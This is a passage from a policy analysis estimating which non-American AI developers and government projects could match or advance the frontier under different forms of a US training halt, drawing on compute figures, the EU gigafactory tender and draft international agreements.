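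Together, the seven sites would have 600,000 H100-equivalents at their minimum full size, about a third of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. That is more than enough to match today's frontier. One large site could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a month. But the governments would get computing time only in proportion to their contribution, about a third at most, and on a third of a large site the same run would take three months. EuroHPC JU wants operators to prioritize exceptionally heavy work, such as training a large model, but only "on a best-efforts basis" and by mutual agreement.

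Most of the money is uncertain. The plan assumes €5 billion from the EU, €5 billion from national governments and €20 billion from private investors. The EU can commit only €1 billion under its current budget, according to *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The rest of its share depends on a budget that member states are still negotiating. If national governments match the first €1 billion, the resulting €2 billion would cover the chip rental for the cheapest attempt to match the frontier, but only if it were all spent on that, and the plan is to spread it over seven sites and several years.

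The bidding deadline has slipped too. Bids were due on 12 November, but Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that the Commission had moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids. That is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because bidders for a contract this large often wait until the last days and 76 groups had expressed interest earlier. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) says the deadline for the medium sites was moved again on 5 November, to 4 February 2027, to give governments time to finish their budget procedures.

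Operators have up to 18 months after signing to open the first phase, so the medium sites may not open before late 2028. Expansion to full size could take another year. The blueprint relied on having five full-size gigafactories by 2027.

### Training across distant sites

A joint project might have to combine machines in several countries. In ordinary training, the chips each process part of a batch, then combine their corrections to the model before starting the next batch. For a model with a trillion parameters, the corrections come to about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Inside a data centre, thousands of fast links carry this data, but a single 100-gigabit-per-second line between two countries would take 160 seconds. If each batch took 10 seconds to compute, the chips would be idle 94% of the time.

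In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo, a way around this. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps, and then the sites average their changes. In the first experiments, which used small models, exchanging updates every 500 steps worked about as well as exchanging them at every step. In the example above, exchanging them every 100 steps would cut the idle time to about 14%. Later versions compress the updates or send them while training continues.

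The method has drawbacks. The copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make the final model worse. Each site needs enough chips to train the whole model, and a slow site can hold up the others.

Developers have used such methods only for fairly small models. In late 2024 the American start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s across three continents. Covenant-72B, from March 2026, is one of the largest models trained this way over the internet. It has 72 billion parameters, and training it on about 1.1 trillion tokens took around 5 × 10²³ operations, or 1/200 of 10²⁶.

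Governments would have it easier than these projects, because they could lease fast lines between a few large sites. Google already trains Gemini across more than one data centre, though the centres are probably close together. Training across distant sites therefore looks like a hard engineering problem rather than a physical limit, but a project that started by trying to solve it would be taking a large risk.

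Training a model across supercomputers with different chips would be harder because the chips need different software. JUPITER and Isambard-AI use Nvidia chips, while LUMI and Alice Recoque use AMD's. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* cites a collaboration between GENCI, France's supercomputing agency, and the University of Bristol to study how centres can train a model together while each keeps its data on site. This could ease governments' worries about sensitive data, but the research project has not shown that the method works for a frontier model.

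It would be simpler to pretrain at one large site and use the others for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Machines that only generate text need to exchange far less data. This arrangement would also fit the blueprint's plan for a few core sites.

### CERN, Airbus and ITER

The blueprint cites earlier international projects as evidence that countries can build difficult things together. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the most encouraging example of how quickly they can do it. Its founding treaty took effect in 1954, and five years later it had the most powerful accelerator in the world. Members pay in proportion to national income, and the budget is now around $1.5 billion a year, slightly more than the cost of renting chips for the cheapest attempt to match the frontier.

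But CERN's treaty requires it to publish its results and stay out of military work. A frontier laboratory that published everything would give its model to countries that had paid nothing. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI relies mainly on trade secrets. Those secrets would be difficult to keep among a dozen governments.

Airbus is a closer match because it had to beat American companies in a market. France and West Germany signed the agreement for its first airliner in 1969, and the aircraft entered service in 1974. Governments lent the money, and each national company built its share of the aircraft. The companies kept secrets from one another and didn't fully merge until 2001. The first Airbus flew with American engines, so a joint project can succeed while depending on an American supplier. But Airbus didn't deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003, and Boeing's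 technology changed far more slowly than AI does.

ITER, the fusion reactor in southern France, shows the risk of dividing a joint project among its members. Seven members signed the agreement in 2006, and most of them contribute by making parts in their own factories. Parts arrived late, some had defects, and the start of operations has slipped from 2016 to 2034. The blueprint would also let members contribute in kind. Chips are easier to combine than reactor parts, but a partnership that gave every member its own piece of the work could have the same problems.

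If American development stopped, a project that took five years, as CERN did, would have a better chance of catching up with the last American models, but Chinese developers would still be moving ahead.

### What the governments would have to give up

Scientists already use the public machines, so clearing JUPITER for four months would delay climate models and drug research, and the countries that paid for it might object. The blueprint says members need to invest much more, which is reasonable but would again involve slow procurement. It also suggests renting chips at the start, but warns that this creates a growing dependence on foreign suppliers.

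Li and Mueller (2026), in *Shared infrastructure can enable sovereign AI*, add that sharing brings legal complications and can tie members to one supplier, so it is not automatically cheaper or safer. Before they join, countries need to know which law applies in an emergency and how they could leave.

National rivalry may be harder to overcome. Ten EU countries have expressed interest in hosting a gigafactory, and France has signalled that it wants to host one alone. But there is at least one joint bid, led by Nokia, from Finland, Estonia and Latvia for a site next to LUMI, according to Lockwood. EuroHPC JU's preliminary plans tied each government's money to a particular host country. Countries that host no site can still buy computing time at other countries' sites, but finance ministers will find it easier to defend spending at home.

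Outside the EU, both South Korea and Canada are funding their own developers. South Korea's planned cluster, Mistral's cluster near Paris and the public machines in the table would together have about 185,000 H100-equivalents, well within the range needed to match today's frontier. But pooling them would require South Korea to share a model it now plans to own. Proponents reply that companies could compete on products built from a shared base model. That might suit Cohere's customers, but Mistral markets itself partly on its ability to train large models, so it would probably want the contract to build the shared model.

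Almost all the chips would be American. Abecassis and colleagues concede in their notes that getting enough compute requires American processors, and that their plan assumes sales will continue. EuroHPC JU wants the gigafactories to be immune to interference from foreign law, yet the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure their hardware, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026). American cloud companies may also rent space at the sites and run their own part. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) calls the plan risky for European independence.

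A partnership that included the Netherlands and South Korea could at least use those countries' exports of chipmaking machines and memory chips to bargain for all its members. But the members would have to agree to risk a trade war for one another, which is a much larger commitment than sharing a supercomputer.

Abecassis and colleagues also argue that the money would not be wasted if the project failed to produce a frontier model, because members would still gain trained staff, data and computers. This is a good reason to build shared computers, but it doesn't make a frontier model more likely.

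The gigafactory tender is the largest joint AI project that governments started in 2026. Eighteen EU countries have signed up to buy computing time through it. Each government that buys time will hold its own share, and the agreement doesn't commit them to train a model together. The EU does have a joint model project, OpenEuroLLM, which began in 2025 with 20 organisations and a budget of €37 million, about 3% of the chip rental cost of the cheapest attempt to match the frontier.

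Companies have moved faster than governments. Cohere and Aleph Alpha went from a partnership to a merger agreement in five months, and Mistral plans to develop frontier models with Saudi Arabia's Humain. Such deals can combine one country's researchers with another's money and chips without a treaty. They leave the companies in charge, whereas Abecassis and colleagues want governments to oversee the work, partly to keep it safe. A government partnership that shared Bengio's support for a ban on superintelligence might well join an American halt.

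## Which developers could carry on under each form of halt

A joint project between governments would take years to set up, so at the start of a US halt only existing companies and laboratories could continue frontier work. Which of them could do so would depend mainly on how the halt is worded.

### A halt on US soil

If the United States banned frontier training only within its borders, American companies would move it abroad. They don't publish how many chips they own or rent in other countries. About three million H100-equivalents are outside the United States and China. If American companies control a third of them, which is a guess, they have about a million abroad, slightly more than OpenAI used for research and development at the end of 2025.

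Some of their larger foreign sites are public knowledge. In October 2025 the London company Nscale announced that it would supply Microsoft with 23,000 GB300 chips at its Loughton data centre, about 52,000 at Narvik in Norway and 12,600 at Sines in Portugal. The finished buildings at Stargate UAE have enough power for up to 63,000 more. With every chip installed, the four sites would have about 380,000 H100-equivalents, as many as OpenAI used at the end of 2024. Some of the chips won't arrive until 2027.

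The companies could free these sites for training by moving other work to the United States, where the halt would still allow inference. American data centres could then serve European users while the chips in Europe trained new models. Replies would take a fraction of a second longer, and the arrangement wouldn't suit customers who need their data to stay in Europe. If the ban applied only above a certain number of operations, small experiments could also stay in America, and only the largest runs would have to move. The chips planned for Loughton could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 50 days.

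Building new sites would take longer. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites Epoch AI data showing that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took around four months, and that the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one takes 12 months. Chips should be easier to get than buildings and electricity, because factories in Taiwan can ship to Norway as easily as to Texas. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. A tenth of those would have almost six times the computing power of the 13,800 chips Mistral is installing near Paris.

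Google DeepMind would continue, though probably after a delay of several months. Most of its TPUs are probably in the United States, and the people who run Gemini day to day now work in California. The law would have to specify whether a researcher in Mountain View may direct a training run in Finland. If that were prohibited, Google would have to rely on its London staff or move people to London.

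Mistral and the other independent developers might be worse off than with no halt, because American companies would compete with them for chips, electricity and engineers in Europe and the Gulf, and could pay far more.

### A halt on US companies

If the ban applied to American companies' operations abroad, it would stop Google DeepMind, the London offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Safe Superintelligence's staff in Tel Aviv. It would also stop G42 in Abu Dhabi if G42 had become an American company by then. Mistral, Cohere and the Korean laboratories could continue.

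Developers outside the halt would probably find chips easier to rent. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If half of that went to research and development, as it did at OpenAI, a halt would free about two million H100-equivalents. Inference might absorb most of them, because Epoch AI also found that demand for AI-generated text was growing much faster than supply. But 5% of the freed chips would be enough for the smallest plausible attempt to match today's frontier.

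The independents would also find hiring easier. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, estimated in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge amount of compute to build a frontier model, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. That number seems low, but if it is roughly right, a few dozen people changing employers could make a large difference. Mistral could offer them a laboratory that already trains large models, and Cohere could offer jobs in Toronto, which is close to home for many Americans. Former Google DeepMind staff might first have to wait out restrictions in their contracts.

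New customers would arrive more slowly, because existing American models would stay on sale. Most customers would have little reason to switch until a foreign model overtook them, unless they feared the United States would cut off access next.

Investors could move their money faster. Mistral called its €3 billion round in September the largest sale of shares by any European technology company, according to ServerNews' *Mistral привлёк €3 млрд с оценкой рыночной стоимости более €21 млрд* (2026). Anthropic planned to raise at least 16 times as much in its stock-market listing. If investors moved 5% of that money to Mistral, they would nearly match the September round.

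Some independents would lose American backing if the law also stopped Americans from financing or assisting frontier training elsewhere. Ineffable Intelligence in London would be very vulnerable because two American venture firms led its only large funding round. Cohere would have to replace the computing power it rents from Boost Run and CoreWeave. Mistral would be less affected because Samsung led its latest round, it trains on its own machines, and Microsoft could remain a customer.

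### A halt with a supply cut

After a supply cut, developers abroad would have only the chips already installed. Mistral's planned cluster shows how much work such a stock could do. At 40% utilisation, with no other use, its 13,800 GB300s would perform:

13,800 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year

This is enough for one to four training runs at today's frontier, but only about 4% of what OpenAI's research chips could perform in a year. An attempt to match the frontier needs 1 to 3 × 10²⁷ operations in total, if experiments and failed runs bring the bill to ten times that of the final run. The next table shows how long that would take, using the pessimistic 8% yearly loss of chips derived from Meta's experience with Llama 3:

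| Chips used for research | Chips lost each year | Years to reach 10²⁷ | Years to reach 3 × 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | none | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| All | 8% | 2.6 | 10 |
| Half | 8% | 5.8 | never |

If half its chips served customers, the shrinking cluster would never reach 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Even with every chip on research, its lifetime total would be about 5 × 10²⁷, roughly what OpenAI's research chips could do in six months.

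In the first few years, failures therefore matter less than customers. Mistral needs customers to repay the loan it used to buy the chips. It could move some customers to its smaller site at Les Ulis, also south of Paris, which w.media describes as a 10-megawatt centre for inference. If that site had as many chips per megawatt as the main cluster, it would hold about 3,000 chips.

Stanciuc reported that Mistral has already sold computing time in data centres that are not yet built. A supply cut would also stop Mistral from equipping those centres, and the buyers might demand time on the existing cluster or a refund.

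Mistral may have more or fewer than 13,800 chips. If the 18,000 GB200 systems that NVIDIA describes are single chips and separate from the 13,800, the two stocks could together perform 10²⁷ operations in a year. If Mistral had only the 3,800 chips it used for Large 4, it would need more than eight years to do the same. The date of a supply cut might matter most in this calculation, because the cut could come before the rest of the cluster was ready.

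Better algorithms would help Mistral catch up with American models, which would have stopped improving. MIRI's draft cites a 2024 estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall threefold each year. At that rate, Mistral's chips could do the work of nine times as many after two years. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly with American researchers halted, but half the usual pace would still help a lot.

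Other owners could get this much from their chips in a year, at the same utilisation and with no other use:

| Installed stock | FLOP a year |
|---|---|
| G42's 35,000 approved chips, if all have arrived | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |
| The seven public machines in Europe and Japan compared earlier | 7 × 10²⁶ |
| South Korea's 13,000 government chips ordered in 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| SoftBank's chips in Japan | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
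| Canada's research clusters | 2 × 10²⁵ |

G42 would have the largest stock under one owner. The public machines and the Korean chips are spread over several sites, and hundreds of other users depend on them.

### Taking over American-run data centres

A government facing a supply cut might consider using the American-run chips in its territory. Those planned for Loughton could perform about 7 × 10²⁶ operations a year, more than Mistral's cluster. Stargate UAE could perform 2 × 10²⁷ a year with a full 200 megawatts in operation.

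Most states have some legal way to seize property in an emergency, but it may not apply here. Since 2023 the French government has been able to requisition goods and services by decree when something threatens activities essential to the life of the nation. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows requisition only in emergencies, such as a war or an event that threatens serious harm to people. Wanting a better AI model would hardly qualify, so ministers would probably need a new law, like the one Parliament passed for British Steel. Taking over a site is easier where a local company owns it. Britain could order Nscale to end Microsoft's lease, and Abu Dhabi already controls the company that built Stargate UAE.

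The American operator could act before officials arrived. Cloud companies manage their sites through central systems that hold the passwords and encryption keys, so from the United States Microsoft could erase the disks and lock out local staff. It could not remove the chips, so engineers could reinstall the machines with open-source software and copies of Nvidia's drivers, unless the operator had set the servers to start only software it had signed. Cloud companies often use this restriction against hackers, and bypassing it on thousands of servers might take months.

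Without Nvidia's support, the new operators would also have to learn to run the cooling and the links between chips. Google's TPUs would be much less useful to them than Nvidia's chips, because Google writes the software that TPUs need and few outsiders have experience with the hardware.

Future chips could be harder to take over. MIRI's draft suggests equipping chips with a mechanism that lets the United States and China disable them remotely if inspectors can't verify how their owners are using them.

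Retaliation would probably deter most governments. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory within days, and carmakers in several countries began running short of simple chips. The Dutch minister suspended the order in November. The United States could do far more damage, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70% of the European cloud market and many hospitals, banks and ministries depend on them.

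A government would therefore gain little from a takeover while it could still buy chips. It would have less to lose after a full cut-off of chips and cloud services, but the UAE would still need American air defences and Britain would still need American intelligence.

### Who could match the frontier, and who could advance it

In the table below, "match" means a developer could, within about three years, train a model as good as the best public models of December 2026. "Advance" means it could then keep improving its models at roughly the recent American pace. The ratings are a judgement based on the estimates above, not a published assessment.

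| Developer | Halt on US soil | Halt on US companies | Halt with a supply cut | Limiting input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American companies abroad, including Google DeepMind | Advance | Neither | Neither | Legal permission |
| Mistral | Match | Match | Match, if it sells little computing time | Chips |
| South Korea's frontier project | Match | Match | Neither, unless its new chips have arrived | Chips and experience |
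| G42 with MBZUAI | Neither | Match, if they recruit abroad | Match, if they recruit abroad and have the chips | Experienced staff |
| Cohere | Neither | Match, if investors pay for it | Neither | Chips it controls |
| Japan's planned company | Neither | Match, if SoftBank pays for it | Neither | Money for a general model |
| A joint European project | Match | Match | Match, if governments clear their supercomputers | Agreement between governments |
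| Humain | Neither | Neither | Neither | Experienced staff |
| Sarvam and BharatGen | Neither | Neither | Neither | Money |

Among the independent developers, Mistral's rating is the least likely to be wrong. Mistral has already trained a model with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a frontier run would be 5 to 15 times larger. South Korea's largest estimated run was a tenth the size of Mistral's. Its new project has money for many more chips, but would need a much bigger jump to reach the frontier.

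G42 may already have enough chips, so Abu Dhabi's rating depends on whether it can hire enough experts. Under a halt on US soil, American companies would still be hiring those experts, quite possibly for work in Abu Dhabi. Many of them might be looking for jobs if the halt applied to US companies instead.

Cohere and the Japanese company also have better ratings under a halt on US companies, because money that would have gone to American laboratories might go to them. The joint European project's rating is the least certain because the project doesn't exist yet. Ineffable isn't in the table because nobody knows how much compute its method needs.

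None of the independents is rated "advance", because even Mistral's record funding round would cover only about a third of what a leading American laboratory spends on research compute in a year. But a developer could advance slowly. If Mistral caught up in 2029 and then took three years to make the progress that American laboratories now make in one, its model would be more capable than any that existed when the halt began.

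### Would governments let them continue?

Few governments could stop a developer quickly under present law. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions and found that almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI there have the power to act on their findings. Laws in these jurisdictions also restrict uses of AI nearly four times as often as they restrict its capabilities. Most of these governments would need new legislation to join an American halt.

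Many governments would have reasons not to hurry to join a halt, especially those of France, Canada and South Korea, which are putting public money into their own developers. If the halt applied to training on US soil, governments might even compete to host American developers' training runs, as they now compete for data centres. Britain is the most likely to join a halt, since its prime minister has asked for an international agreement.

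Governments that would otherwise let their developers carry on might change their minds under American pressure. A US government that had stopped its own companies for fear of superintelligence would be unlikely to tolerate foreign companies continuing, and it could threaten to cut off chip supplies without actually doing so. South Korea, Japan and the Gulf states rely on the United States for military protection as well as chips. France may be the hardest to persuade because it has its own nuclear weapons and has long been willing to disagree with the United States.

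Other governments might also take the American halt as evidence of the danger, reasoning that a country wouldn't give up its lead in such a valuable technology without good reason. They might equally suspect that the halt was temporary, or that secret military work was continuing. Their judgment would depend largely on whether American officials shared what had alarmed them.

### What draft agreements would do with other countries

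MIRI's draft, published in November 2025, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations everywhere and require on-site American and Chinese inspectors to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. A.X K1 took twice the 10²⁴ limit to train, and Mistral Large 4 took about twenty times the limit. The draft would also limit further training of existing models to 10²³ operations. Mistral's three weeks of reinforcement learning on Large 4 are estimated to have used more than that.

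Other countries could join, but the United States and China would make the decisions as the two members of the Executive Council, and could amend the agreement without anyone else's consent. They might later admit countries with particular influence over AI to the Council, possibly including the Netherlands or South Korea. A country that joined the agreement could keep its chips and run existing models on them, but it would have to report every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and accept inspections.

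Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines to make them, to countries that stayed out. Companies in those countries could still rent computing from members, whose inspectors would check that nobody was using it for banned training. Given credible evidence that a country was trying to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage, seize or bomb its data centres. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters before leaving.

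Stopping chip sales would do little about clusters that already exist, so the draft needs the threat of force. MIRI thinks intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents, and Mistral's, near Paris, is three and a half times that size and has been reported in newspapers. But an attack on it is hard to imagine, because France has nuclear weapons and belongs to NATO. The threat is therefore credible mainly against weaker countries.

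*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a gentler design, the Secure Chips Agreement, under which a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. This would allow supervised frontier training instead of banning it, and American allies could join a shared US-led project. Belfield notes that suppliers could enforce such a rule more easily than nuclear export controls, because many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 for controlled nuclear goods. Belfield says the case weakens if better algorithms or training across distant sites reduce the need for big clusters. Both algorithms and multi-site training have advanced since 2024.

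India might object to either plan. It refused to sign the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which reserved certain rights for five countries, and later built its own weapons.

In a July 2026 paper on how an agreement of this kind should end, Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries sign but that some countries with much weaker AI industries might not. NATO includes France, Britain and Canada but not South Korea, Japan, India or the Gulf states. Finke expects signatories to press the others to join, and thinks all the countries able to host frontier development probably would.

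The proposed agreement would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely raising the limits. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A member could also leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances.

Finke includes this exit because of countries outside the agreement. In the example, one such country buys enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre. Members then need time to resume their own work before that country catches up, and four months is about how long the fastest data centre took to build. Finke would leave the exit out if no outside country could realistically develop frontier AI. A small developer could therefore end an agreement by giving a large member a reason to leave, even without building superintelligence.

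How easily that could happen depends on the limit. Finke envisages a limit of roughly the amount of computation one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run. About 325 H100s could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, and many universities and companies have that many. Under MIRI's limit, the exit would need a different trigger, because otherwise any member could use it on the first day. Members that could track chip sales would also have more warning than Finke assumes, as the paper acknowledges.

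### Too small to matter, or a refuge for money and people?

One view is that developers outside the United States and China are too small to defeat a halt. Mistral's models are at least half a year behind, and a halt would leave it with less American work to learn from. Even its planned cluster would have less computing power than the TPUs Broadcom ships in two days.

The opposing view is that these developers' present size is a poor guide to what they could do under a halt, because they would receive the money and people that American laboratories could no longer use. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, estimates that only hundreds or a few thousand people have the skills to improve AI algorithms. A group that small could move to these developers quickly, and some of its members would probably want to continue their work.

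Which developers could carry on depends largely on how the halt is worded. Under a halt on US soil, money and people would mostly follow the American companies abroad, and the independents would get little. The independents would gain most under a halt on US companies, because they could hire the staff, raise the money and buy the chips. Their current size is therefore a poorer guide to what they could do under this halt than under the others. Under a supply cut, they could still attract staff and money but would have few chips to use. Smugglers might bring in some thousands of chips, as they have in Russia.

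The US government could also try to keep the researchers. If Anyone Builds It suggests paying them to do other work, as the United States did for former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. Paying 2,000 people $1 million a year each would cost $2 billion, much less than one leading laboratory spends on research compute. Some researchers would refuse, and those who care most about building superintelligence might be the hardest to persuade.

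MIRI's authors fall between the two views. They expected that if only the United States halted, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also halted but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they thought the next developer would need "a couple of years". That is close to the estimate for Mistral if it used all its chips for research. Both estimates are for catching up with the frontier, and nobody knows how much further away superintelligence is.

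For a halt of a year or two, the independents are probably too small to matter. But ControlAI wants its measures to hold for at least 20 years, which would give even a slow developer time to pass the last American models. Cutting off the supply of AI chips might not stay effective for that long. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that a technologically advanced country would need more than ten years to copy the AI chip supply chain, so a country that started when the halt began could finish well before the 20 years were over.
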